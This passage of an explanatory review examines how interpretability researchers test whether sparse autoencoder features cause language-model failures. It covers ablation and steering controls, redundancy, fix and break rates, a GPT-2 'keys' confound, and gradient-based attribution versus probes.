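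An induction test can expose this kind of redundancy, because raising A in a success where neither feature fires produces a failure. Joint ablation works too, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 146 features that passed Moghadasi and Ghaderi's correction form 10,585 pairs and 508,080 triples. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which keeps the most effective ablation and looks for the next one with the first still in place. If ablating any one feature alone leaves the outcome the same, the search can't choose a first ablation by outcome, so it needs a finer measure than success or failure, such as the probability of the wrong action.

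Redundancy can also stay hidden until someone intervenes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant whom a lender rejects because she is a woman. Her credit is also bad, but the lender never checks it. If we change only her gender, the lender checks her credit and still rejects her, so her gender seems not to matter. If we also keep the credit check from running, as in the original case, changing her gender changes the decision. The equivalent test for features is to ablate A while holding B at its activation from the original run, so that B can't take over.

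Language models contain backup components. Mueller cites attention heads that take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally perform a task. He also says that, as of 2024, nobody had shown the simpler pattern, in which two sufficient causes are active at once, in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so ablating any one component has a measurable effect. Redundancy is a reason to doubt a null result, but it could be used to excuse any null result, so a researcher who appeals to it should test for it.

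The researcher may also have edited the wrong layer or token. In GPT-2 small, Munigety found that information about the recipient is located at the name's own token in the early layers, and that the last token becomes the main site of the prediction only in layers 10 and 11. Editing the last token in layer 3 would be too early to remove that information, while editing the name's token in layer 11 would probably be too late, because attention heads would already have copied the name elsewhere.

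The harmful information may also lie in the reconstruction error, which ablation leaves unchanged. Researchers working on Gemma 2 2B replaced the errors at the last token of a grammar prompt with their averages in nearly every layer. The model kept only about 13% of its ability to choose the right verb form, where 0% is its performance with every component replaced by its average. Restoring a small group of features in later layers brought the ability back. The errors had evidently been feeding into features that the SAEs did capture. If a failure started in the same way, ablating features at an early layer would miss it.

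Replacing the whole residual-stream vector, including the error, can help separate these cases. If a vector from a matched successful run makes the failed episode succeed and ablating the feature does not, the relevant information was at that position but in another part of the vector. Tiwari and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind in Gemma 2 9B. Removing the entire direction that a truth probe reads changed 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. Ablating 16 features related to that direction changed 12.1%, so those features accounted for about two-thirds of the effect.

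Finally, the feature may encode the fact that the agent has made an error without anything later in the model using that information to choose an action. A feature can even affect other features and still make no difference to the outcome. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have lived if there had been no boulder. The researcher therefore has to measure the outcome itself, because tracing a feature's influence to some other harmful feature doesn't show that it changes the outcome.

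Small samples also limit what suppression can show. If suppressing a feature fixes none of ten failures, the true fix rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

### Why finding an effect is not enough

A large edit can change an outcome for reasons unrelated to what the feature represents. If an agent fails because it keeps repeating the same tool call, almost any disturbance might break the loop, and the researcher would record a rescue. Inducing a failure is even easier to misread, because a strong enough push in nearly any direction will make an agent fail.

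Cheng and colleagues suppressed three features in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 while it reasoned about mathematics problems. Suppressing one of them made the output 454% longer and cut the variety of its vocabulary by 63%, and the model stopped putting its final answers in the required box. They interpret the extra length as compensation for lost reasoning. But suppressing either of the other two features also produced longer and more repetitive text, with almost no boxed answers. They chose all three features for their high total activation, so suppressing any of them was a large edit. General damage to the model explains the shared pattern at least as well as compensation does. An equally large edit to unrelated features could help distinguish the two explanations, but the main results don't include one.

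To separate these explanations, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three small chat models at a range of strengths, using one feature, several features together or a random direction. The features distinguished the models' answers to introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", from their answers to practical requests. On Qwen3-1.7B, suppressing any one of three such features at a strength of 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three at that strength produced text laid out like a recipe but filled with meaningless codes.

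Suppressing three features together moves the vector further than suppressing one, so a larger effect from joint suppression doesn't by itself show that the features share a function. The combined push had a length of about 955, so the fair comparison was with a single feature at 1,000. At roughly equal distortion, the meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs under joint suppression, 1 of 90 under single suppression and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Joint suppression clearly produced the codes more often than random directions did. Its difference from single suppression is less certain because their confidence intervals meet at the edges.

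They also tried five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined push. None of the 360 outputs contained the codes, but between 8% and 54% of the outputs in each set were degenerate in some other way, such as looping, compared with 4% for the original set. Suppressing other features could therefore also damage outputs, but of the sets tested, only the original produced the codes. On Llama 3.1 8B, joint suppression broke 21% of the practical answers, and suppressing a single feature with a push of about the same size broke 12.5%. With 24 outputs in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Random directions broke none of 120. Much of the apparent interaction between features on Llama may have come from the larger size of the combined push.

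These pushes were very large. Qwen's residual-stream vectors had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompt and 840 on the text the model wrote, so a push of 1,000 was longer than many of the vectors it changed. By contrast, Tiwari and colleagues' ablation of their 16 features removed 5.7% of the vector's length on average.

### Controls

The most important control is a different edit of the same size. Researchers often ablate an equal number of randomly chosen features, but most features are inactive at any given token. If 100 of 16,384 features are active at a token, a random set of 16 will include only 0.1 of them on average, so ablating it will usually change nothing. This weakens one comparison in Tiwari and colleagues, where ablating 16 random features changed 0.8% of answers. Their better control ablated the 16 features most closely aligned with the truth probe. These made up 13.9%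 of the vector's length, more than twice as much as the 16 features being tested, yet ablating them changed only 6.1% of answers, compared with 12.1% for the tested features, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference.

Random directions are a useful comparison for steering, but they can also damage the model's output. At a strength of 1,000, they reduced the variety of Qwen's vocabulary to 65% of normal. A researcher therefore has to compare the amount and kind of damage each edit does.

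Testing a feature at several strengths can show that a convincing result depends on the strength chosen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a Qwen feature whose strongest examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers. Strengthening the feature by 500 lowered the rate to 34.4%, and weakening it by 1,000 lowered it to 3.1%. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that the feature suppresses disclaimers, and the second that it promotes them.

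The effect of ablation also depends on how many features are removed. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of the features that ranked highly on both their measures, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last features added pushed in the opposite direction. Testing only the full set would have missed the larger effect of the first 96.

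Testing an edit on unrelated tasks helps show whether it is specific. If suppressing a feature thought to cause coding errors also makes the model worse at writing recipes, either the feature does more than cause coding errors or the edit is doing general damage. Ablation to zero is better suited to this test than steering or clamping, because it changes nothing where the feature is inactive, while they change every token in every task.

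Fluency checks need to catch more than obvious breakdown. Simple detectors flag very short outputs or the same word repeated many times in a row. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened the disclaimer feature by 500, such a detector flagged none of the 96 outputs. Only 12 passed a stricter check that tested for repeated five-word phrases and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The other 84 repeated phrases about contemplation. For an agent, an equivalent check would also test whether tool calls are still valid, since fluent text can contain a useless command.

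Researchers need both the fix rate and the break rate, because an ablation can make answers less accurate while leaving every output well formed. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma to answer factual questions falsely, so its answers were factually right only 40.3% of the time. Ablating their 16 features changed 90 of 800 answers, and every output was still a valid "True" or "False". But 86 of the 90 changes went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually right answers fell to 33.0%. These totals imply that the ablation corrected 16 of 478 wrong answers, a fix rate of about 3%, and spoiled 74 of 322 right ones, a break rate of about 23%. The ablation biased Gemma towards "False" instead of making it answer truthfully again.

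A high fix rate can be just as empty. If an edit made the model answer true-or-false questions at random, it would fix half of the wrong answers and break half of the right ones. For an agent that fails a share $b$ of its episodes, the change in its overall success rate is

$$b \times \text{fix rate} - (1-b) \times \text{break rate} .$$

If an agent fails 20% of the time, an edit that fixes 40% of its failures and breaks 10% of its successes leaves its failure rate unchanged. The feature may still have caused some of the failures while also contributing to the successes.

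An ablation's effect may also depend on the particular SAE, since training the same kind of SAE twice from different random starting points can produce different dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which works with images, pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, ablates both and compares their effects on the model's output. The second feature passes the test if its effect is in the same direction and at least half as large. If a failure-mode feature had no such counterpart in a second SAE, its apparent causal role might partly reflect how the first SAE happened to divide up the vector.

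### A five-stage method

Munigety arranges tests like these into a method for moving from a correlation to a causal claim:

1. State what the study is looking for and what result would count as success or failure.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Intervene on them.
4. Repeat the tests on changed inputs.
5. Measure how the features perform as monitors alongside other safeguards.

Its most useful rule is that a feature remains a candidate until an intervention on it shifts behaviour in the predicted direction.

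The demonstration uses GPT-2 small and the same task of naming who receives an object, with 16 possible names. Munigety trained a small SAE with 1,024 features on the model's layer 9 and found, for every name, a feature that fired strongly when that person was the recipient and weakly when they were the giver. Ablating one of these features weakened the model's preference for the right name on that person's prompts and had almost no effect on the other prompts. The preference fell by an average of 0.67 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) from a baseline of about 3.7, although the paper later gives the average drop as 0.89. When 15 of the features were ablated together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

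Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways to find the answer. The 15-feature test supports this less than it seems to, because each feature mattered only on prompts about its own name. On any one prompt, the 15 ablations removed about one relevant feature. The result shows that GPT-2 small can usually name Mary without its Mary feature. To test whether several features provide the name redundantly, a researcher would have to remove all the features that carry Mary's name on the same prompt.

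Munigety's prediction about the ablations was also too broad for any result to contradict. It allowed for features that were necessary, that only contributed, or that had no effect. A more useful prediction for a failure-mode feature would specify a minimum fix rate, a maximum break rate and the control that the feature has to beat.

When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still fired at nearly their old strength, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the name Sid, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature can therefore remain a reliable sign of something after losing most of its causal effect, and a researcher who checked only that it still fired would miss the change.

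Munigety suggests that small, specific effects like these are typical of large models, whose features would then neither control an outcome nor do nothing. One small model and one sentence template can't establish that. Munigety also ablated features without inducing them, and did not use a random edit of equal size as a control. A more basic limitation for studying failure is that GPT-2 small answered every unedited prompt correctly, so the ablations had no failures to correct.

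## What happened when the strongest correlate of failure was ablated?

Ablating the feature that best separated GPT-2 small's failures from its successes did not fix the failures. In an experiment published in May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature on the 45 prompts where it mattered, and the model's correct answers fell from three to two. This is the clearest published test of a failure correlate, but it did not involve an agent. GPT-2 small only read one sentence and supplied one name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose such a small task partly so that a person could inspect every prompt, which also makes their reasoning easy to check.

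### The task and the leading feature

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". A model can find it by listing the names so far, dropping the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced most of this procedure to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 use that information to make later heads attend less to "John", and three heads in layers 9 and 10 copy "Mary" to the output.

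Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts by randomly filling four sentence templates from lists of 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of them right. For each prompt, they averaged each layer-8 feature's activation over the last three tokens. Feature 17,491, the strongest correlate of failure with a Cohen's d of 2.93, averaged 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes.

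The feature's label was about cryptographic keys, and one of the eight objects was "the keys". Before running their controls, Moghadasi and Ghaderi thought the word might have activated a feature for encryption, which then disrupted the search for the right name.

### A detector for one word

The results look different when we split the prompts by object.

| Object in the prompt | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
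|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys" | 42 | 3 | 93.3% |
| Any of the other seven | 19 | 236 | 7.5% |

Feature 17,491 fired on 42 failures and 3 successes. Those are exactly the counts for "the keys", and the feature was essentially silent on the other seven objects. It therefore appears to fire whenever the prompt contains "keys". Anyone could make the same prediction without looking inside the model, by marking each prompt yes or no for that word. The AUC of a yes/no marker is the average of two shares, the failures it marks and the successes it leaves unmarked:

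$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{42}{61} + \frac{236}{239}\right) \approx 0.838 .$$

Moghadasi and Ghaderi report an AUC of 0.839 for the feature, so the strength of its activation adds almost no predictive information beyond the presence of the word.

The feature's activation averaged 10.285 over the 61 failures, but all of it came from 42 prompts, so the average on those prompts was about 14.9. Its average over the 239 successes was 0.182, all from 3 prompts, so the average on those was about 14.5. The feature was therefore about as active on the three "keys" prompts that GPT-2 small got right as on the 42 that it got wrong. Three prompts are very few, but they show that activation at roughly this strength was not always enough to cause failure.

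Averaging over the last three tokens made this result likely. In a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", those tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the average includes the object word. If one object is hard for the model, any feature that activates on that object will rank highly as a correlate of failure.

Many of the other 145 significant features were probably also significant because of the word "keys". When Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the "keys" prompts and repeated the search on the remaining 255, only 5 features passed the Holm correction, and the largest d fell to 1.40. Part of that drop comes from having only 19 failures left, which makes any difference harder to detect. Feature 10,036, which was more active on successes (2.75 on average, against 1.19 on failures), also looks like a plausible explanation. Its label is about giving or offering things to others, which fits a task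 about handing over objects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention it as modest support for the known mechanism, but it did not pass the correction on the prompts without "keys".

### The ablation

Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution from the input to layer 8 at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts and had GPT-2 small answer again. It went from 3 right answers (6.7%) to 2 (4.4%), which they describe as a shift in the wrong direction. The model always gave its most likely token, so the difference isn't sampling noise, but one answer is too small a difference to show whether ablation would help or hurt on average.

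The ablation fixed between zero and two of the 42 failures, or less than 5%. The totals don't give the exact number, but only two answers were right after the ablation, so it fixed at most two failures, and it fixed two only if it also broke all three original successes. If we treat the prompts as a random sample of similar ones, even two fixes would put the true rate below about 14% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that, on prompts of this kind, removing the feature at layer 8 rarely restores the right answer. A null result on only ten failures would leave far more room for a real effect.

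Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change. The feature was inactive on those prompts, so ablating it subtracted almost nothing, and the unchanged accuracy is little evidence that the edit was precise.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature is "a correlate, not a sufficient cause at this layer". The ablation shows that most of these failures occur even without the feature. It remains untested whether raising the feature to its "keys" level would make the model fail on prompts about a drink or a book.

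Their scoring could also have hidden a partial effect, because they counted an answer as right only if the first word the model produced was the correct name. If the ablation had raised the probability of "Mary" from 5% to 30% while another word stayed ahead at 35%, the audit would have recorded no change. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the two names, which would have shown a shift between the names even if the model's answer stayed the same. Adding such a measure to the ablation would show whether removing the feature had an effect too small to change the answer.

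### The prediction baseline and the seed check

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran two more controls and present all three as tests that a claim about mechanism should pass. In one, they trained a logistic regression to predict failure from the SAE features and another to predict it from the raw 768-number vector that goes into the SAE. They tested both on held-out prompts.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
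|---|---|
| Top feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
| Top 50 features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw vector | 0.929 |

The raw vector predicts failure as well as the top 100 features do, so researchers who only want to predict failures on this task don't need the SAE. But the comparison doesn't show what causes the failures. The SAE computes its features from the raw vector, so any information in the features must already be in the vector. The table could therefore have been the same even if one feature caused every failure.

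The table does help with the causal question in one way, by showing that ten features predict failure no better than one. This suggests that the next nine features carry the same information as feature 17,491, namely whether the prompt contains "keys". They separate failures from successes nearly as well, with values of d from 2.90 down to 2.66. Ablating feature 17,491 left all nine in place.

For the seed check, Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the prompts with five different random seeds and repeated the search each time, using the same model and SAE. The failure rate on the "keys" prompts averaged 85.2% and ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%, with the main run at the top of that range. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the main run. Feature 7,536 ranked first twice, and features 10,960 and 19,149 once each.

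They take this as evidence that the effect of the word is real and that the identity of the leading feature is unreliable. Both conclusions are fair, but all three replacements were already among the top five features in the main run, within 0.15 of feature 17,491 on Cohen's d. When several features mark the same word almost equally well, a fresh set of prompts can easily change their order. Whether or not the order changes, it doesn't show which features have a causal effect, and the ablation is the only one of the three controls that tests for one.

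### The word as the cause

The audit does contain strong causal evidence, but it concerns the prompt. Because the program picked objects at random, comparing "the keys" with the other seven objects is effectively a randomised experiment on the input. Including "the keys" raised the failure rate by about 86 percentage points. Chance differences in names, places or templates could not plausibly explain a gap that large, which appeared in all five runs.

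The other objects narrow the cause further. Four of them also begin with "the" ("the ball", "the gift", "the bag" and "the flowers"), and "the flowers" is plural as well. None of the seven failed more than 16.2% of the time. The trouble therefore comes from the word "keys" itself, and the simplest diagram that fits the results is the one for a confounder:

> "keys" in the prompt → feature 17,491 fires
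>
> "keys" in the prompt → failure

The lower arrow still has to run through the model's activations, and the audit doesn't show which ones.

Researchers had reasons to expect the object to matter. In a comment on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, a companion post to Wang and colleagues' paper, one of the researchers notes that "a dog" is a plausible continuation when someone gives a bone, while a kiss makes a person's name more likely. The researcher predicted that extra components would interfere with the known heads in such cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found signs of this. They ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts, replaced the activations outside the known heads with activations from other prompts, and compared the output with that of the intact model. The match was worst on several prompts about a kiss, a necklace or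 a basketball. The intact model still named the right person in the ten worst cases, so these were not failures of the model, but they suggest that parts of the model outside the known heads respond to the object.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that their eight objects come from Wang and colleagues' original lists, and that earlier work treats them as interchangeable. The data set that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used has a different eight: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. Only "drink" appears in both lists. Earlier results on the task may therefore not cover "the keys".

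### What counted as a failure

The overall failure rate is also puzzling. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (IOI stands for indirect object identification) tested about 9 million prompts, covering every combination of the original names, places and objects in one version of the templates. The model preferred the wrong name on 1.35% of them. At that rate, about 4 of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts would fail, but 61 did.

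The difference in scoring explains at least part of the gap. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the right name to beat every word in the vocabulary, so an answer of "the" or "her" counts as a failure even if the model strongly prefers Mary to John. Wang and colleagues found that the right name received a probability of only 49% on average, leaving 51% for all other words. The ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list involve six different prompts. On those six, GPT-2 small's second choice was "the" four times, "her" once and the giver's name once.

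This suggests a more mundane explanation for the "keys" failures. People often write about the keys to the house or the keys to the car, so the most natural word after "gave the keys to" may well be "the". If GPT-2 small usually answered that way, it wrote acceptable English that the scoring rule marked wrong. In that case, nothing disrupted its search for a name, and there is no reason to expect a feature for encryption to have caused the failures. This is a guess, but it is easy to check because Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the model's answer to every prompt.

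Failures can cluster around names as well as objects. In the run of 9 million prompts, GPT-2 small failed on a large share of sentences in which Lisa gives something to Katie, and on average it favoured neither name by much. It also did poorly when Lisa gave something to Alicia, Michelle and several others. A feature that recognised "Lisa" would have correlated with failure in that data set for the same reason that feature 17,491 did here.

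### Three readings that remain open

The audit rules out only the narrow claim that most of the "keys" failures required feature 17,491 to be active at the input to layer 8. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer three other explanations and don't choose between them. The feature may be a by-product, and the error may already have occurred before layer 8. Several features may contribute to the failures together, so that removing one changes too little. Or an earlier layer may be the right place to intervene.

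The by-product and earlier-layer readings both imply that the ablation came too late. This is plausible given the order of events that Wang and colleagues found. By the input to layer 8, two of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name have already run. If "keys" had disrupted them, removing the feature afterwards would not undo the mistake. An earlier ablation could be tested at layer 4, where the same set of SAEs includes a feature that Neuronpedia lists for words related to encryption keys (number 7,603). A researcher would first have to check that it fires on these prompts, because a similar label doesn't guarantee it.

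Testing the shared-effect reading requires ablating the leading features together. On the failures, the average activations of the nine runners-up add up to about 7.3, compared with 10.3 for feature 17,491, so ablating only that feature may have left a good deal of activity related to "keys". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces a technique called Shift, which ablates a group of features together to make a classifier less sensitive to unintended signals. Redundancy is also possible in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

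A researcher could narrow the choice by changing "the keys" to "the ball" in a failed prompt, using a prompt where this change makes the model answer correctly. The two prompts have the same number of tokens and are identical up to the object. Copying every vector entering layer 8 from the "ball" run into the "keys" run would have to restore the right answer, because the later layers receive no other input. The harmful difference is therefore somewhere in the input to layer 8, whichever reading is correct, and the researcher needs to find which part of it matters. Copying only the vector at the object word would show whether later layers still take the harmful information from there. Copying only the vector at the final "to", where the model predicts its answer, would show whether the information had already moved there. The researcher could then ablate features at whichever position restored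 the correct name.

Nobody seems to have published such a test, a replication of the audit, or a reply to it. The code is public, and the original run took about 20 minutes on a laptop.

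## Do association scores predict the effect of an intervention?

Association scores poorly predict the effect of an intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared association scores with intervention effects in four language models. A feature's association with the right answer was a weak predictor of how much editing the feature would change that answer, and it often predicted a change in the wrong direction. The study used single-step tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and did not test agents. But its mathematical argument applies to any search that compares recorded activations with outcomes, including a search for failure-mode features.

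In one example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. A statistical importance method selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability to 35.3%, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches between rank and effect are.

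### The effect of a small edit

Let $H$ be the model's activations at every token after the first, and let $F(H)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast $F$ rises as each number in $H$ increases. An edit adds some vector $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. If the edit is small, we can estimate the change in $F$ by multiplying each number's change by its slope and adding up the results. Averaging over prompts gives what Guo and colleagues call the intervention attribution:

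$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big].$$

This first-order estimate treats $F$ as linear near the original activations. For ablation at one token, the estimated change in $F$ is the feature's activation times the slope of $F$ along the feature's direction, with the sign reversed. If a feature's activation is 8 and $F$ falls by 0.05 per unit of activation, ablation is estimated to raise $F$ by 0.4. If the slope is zero, the estimate is zero, even when the feature's activation closely tracks the outcome.

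The estimate takes less compute than actual ablation, which needs a separate run for each feature. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives every slope for a prompt, and multiplication then gives a prediction for every feature. Researchers had already used this shortcut under the name attribution patching. Guo and colleagues use it as the standard for judging association scores.

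### Why activations and outcomes can't determine the effect

Suppose again that two features always have equal activations, and that a researcher records a score for each episode, where higher is better. The score is 0 when both activations are 0, −1 when both are 1, and −2 when both are 2. The table lists four rules that the model could be following, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two activations. All four fit the recorded scores perfectly.

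| Rule | Score with both features at 2 | Score after ablating feature 1 | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-x_1$ | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| $-x_2$ | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| $-3x_1 + 2x_2$ | −2 | 4 | +6 |
| $x_1 - 2x_2$ | −2 | −4 | −2 |

Every recorded episode lies on the line $x_1 = x_2$, but the ablation moves the model to (0, 2), which is off that line. We can add any multiple of $x_1 - x_2$ to a rule without changing its score on the line, so the records are compatible with an effect of any size in either direction. A correlation, Cohen's d, AUC or probe computed from these records would be the same under all four rules.

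Guo and colleagues prove the general version. If the average edit is not a linear combination of the differences between observed activation vectors, the observed activations and outcomes are compatible with every possible value of $\alpha$. The proof adds to $F$ a linear term that is zero at every observed point but slopes in an unobserved direction. Assuming that $F$ is smooth doesn't rule out this term, because linear functions are smooth. Only some other knowledge of the model could do so.

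In their data, about 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. The figure is this high partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in a group. Eleven points can differ along at most ten directions, while a single token's vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. More prompts would cover more directions, but even 500 episodes with one recorded vector each would differ along at most 499, so most searches for failure-mode features face the same limit.

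The limit applies only when a researcher has the records but not the model. With the model, the researcher can calculate its slopes at the observed points, even in directions in which the records never vary.

### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

Association scores rank features without predicting a particular change, so Guo and colleagues turned association into a prediction with a simple probe. They fitted a straight line relating the outcome to how far the last token's vector points along the feature's direction. Multiplying the line's slope by the average change that an edit makes to that quantity gives the probe's prediction, $\rho$. Its distance from $\alpha$ splits exactly into three parts:

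$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e .$$

The term $s$, called the Stein residual, is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the model's local slope. Suppose an activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the outcome is the activation cubed. The line fitted through these two points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at each point is 3, so the probe predicts a third of the first-order effect.

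The omitted-variable term, $c$, comes from anything that varies with the feature in the records but doesn't change with the edit. If two activations are always equal and only the second affects the outcome, a probe on the first predicts an effect of 1 when the real effect is 0. The term also covers activations at tokens the probe doesn't read. If a feature fires only early in a prompt, a probe that reads the last token predicts no effect from ablating it, although the ablation may change the answer.

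The last term, $e$, matters when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. Ablation removes more where a feature is stronger, and the model may also be more sensitive there. Suppose the activation is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the outcome is a quarter of the activation squared. The local slope is 0 where the activation is 0 and 1 where it is 2, so $\alpha$ is −1. The probe uses only the average edit and predicts −0.5. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so $e$ is zero for steering.

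This last example also shows a weakness in $\alpha$. Ablating the feature lowers the outcome from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and doesn't change it on the others, so the average effect is −0.5. The probe predicts this effect correctly, but the gradient overstates it because the slope flattens as the activation approaches zero. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether gradients predict the effects of real ablations.

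### How well gradients predicted real edits

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The models completed 11 kinds of task, including capitals, antonyms, arithmetic and the gift-giving sentences that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. The table compares each method's predictions with the measured effects of ablating one feature at a time.

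| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction: gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right direction: probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with real effect: gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with real effect: probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe looks worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over the whole prompt, which removed nearly all of these zeros. The predictions of those probes still disagreed with the direction of $\alpha$ in 16% to 54% of cases. On the two Gemma models they disagreed in about half of cases, which is about as reliable as guessing.

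The gradient's advantage is uneven. On the Gemma models, it usually predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but its correlation with the size of the effect was only about 0.6. It would be good for rejecting edits that have an effect in the wrong direction, but less good for ranking the rest.

For steering, the researchers chose features with large probe slopes. The probe overstated the features' effects by a factor of about 130 to 400, while the gradient predicted the right direction for all 380 combinations of feature and task. However, the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a first-order estimate is very unlikely to fail for changes that small. When the step was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, the gradient still predicted the right direction in at least 93% of cases. At five times that size, its error was more than half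 the predicted effect in 39% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and how the features were chosen.

Guo and colleagues also used gradients to choose features. For 28 combinations of model and task, they selected up to ten features with each of several methods, then ablated each set on prompts not used for selection. The gradient-selected sets had larger average effects than the correlation-selected sets in all 28 cases. The method closest to a search by Cohen's d chose features by the difference in average activation between prompts with the best and worst outcomes. The gradient-selected sets had larger effects than those sets in 24 of 28 cases, but they had no average advantage on Gemma 2 2B, and the overall advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their advantage over the importance method was also uncertain.

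The comparison counted changes in either direction, so a set of features could win by making the answers much worse. To repair failures, a researcher would use the gradient to find features whose ablation should raise the probability of the right answer.

### What a gradient needs

Calculating a gradient requires access to the model's weights, which rules out models available only through an online service. It also requires an output that changes smoothly as the activations change. The probability of a known answer changes this way, and Guo and colleagues supplied the answer's text to measure that probability.

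An episode's final success changes in jumps, because the agent samples a command, a computer runs it, and a test at the end returns pass or fail. If a small edit raises the probability of the right command from 30% to 31%, the same random draw will almost always produce the same command, and the episode will end as before. The slope of the final score is then zero, except at the rare point where the command changes. There the score jumps and has no slope. The chance of success over many reruns may change smoothly, but estimating it requires those reruns, and a researcher who can do that many can ablate the feature directly.

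Researchers can still use the gradient for a single action. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, 45 backward passes would predict how ablating each of the 146 significant features would change the probability of the right name on the "keys" prompts. In an agent, researchers could take the gradient of the difference in log-probability between a harmful command and a better one at the step where the run went wrong. This would predict an ablation's effect on that command, but whether the episode succeeds would depend on everything that follows.

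Like single-feature ablation, gradients can miss redundant features. When two features have already pushed the model's response to its limit, the gradients for both are near zero.

### "Reasoning features" that respond to a few words

Several studies have found "reasoning features" in the same way that others look for failure features, by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with text in which it does not. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features track reasoning or only the words that accompany it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d.

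Researchers found the words and short phrases that most strongly activated each candidate feature, then inserted a few of them, typically three words, at the start of text that contained no reasoning or throughout it. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. For the rest, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and rewrote genuine reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature no longer activated. No feature passed all the tests.

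They use an idealised calculation to trace this pattern to how SAEs are trained. Suppose a piece of reasoning adds 1.0 to one direction because it contains the word "wait". The content of the reasoning adds a vector of the same length, but spread over 100 orthogonal directions at 0.1 each. A sparsity penalty that lowers every activation by 0.2, to a minimum of zero, leaves the "wait" feature at 0.8 and removes the other hundred. Similarly, if a failure takes many forms but often comes with the same phrase, the SAE could learn a feature for the phrase rather than the failure.

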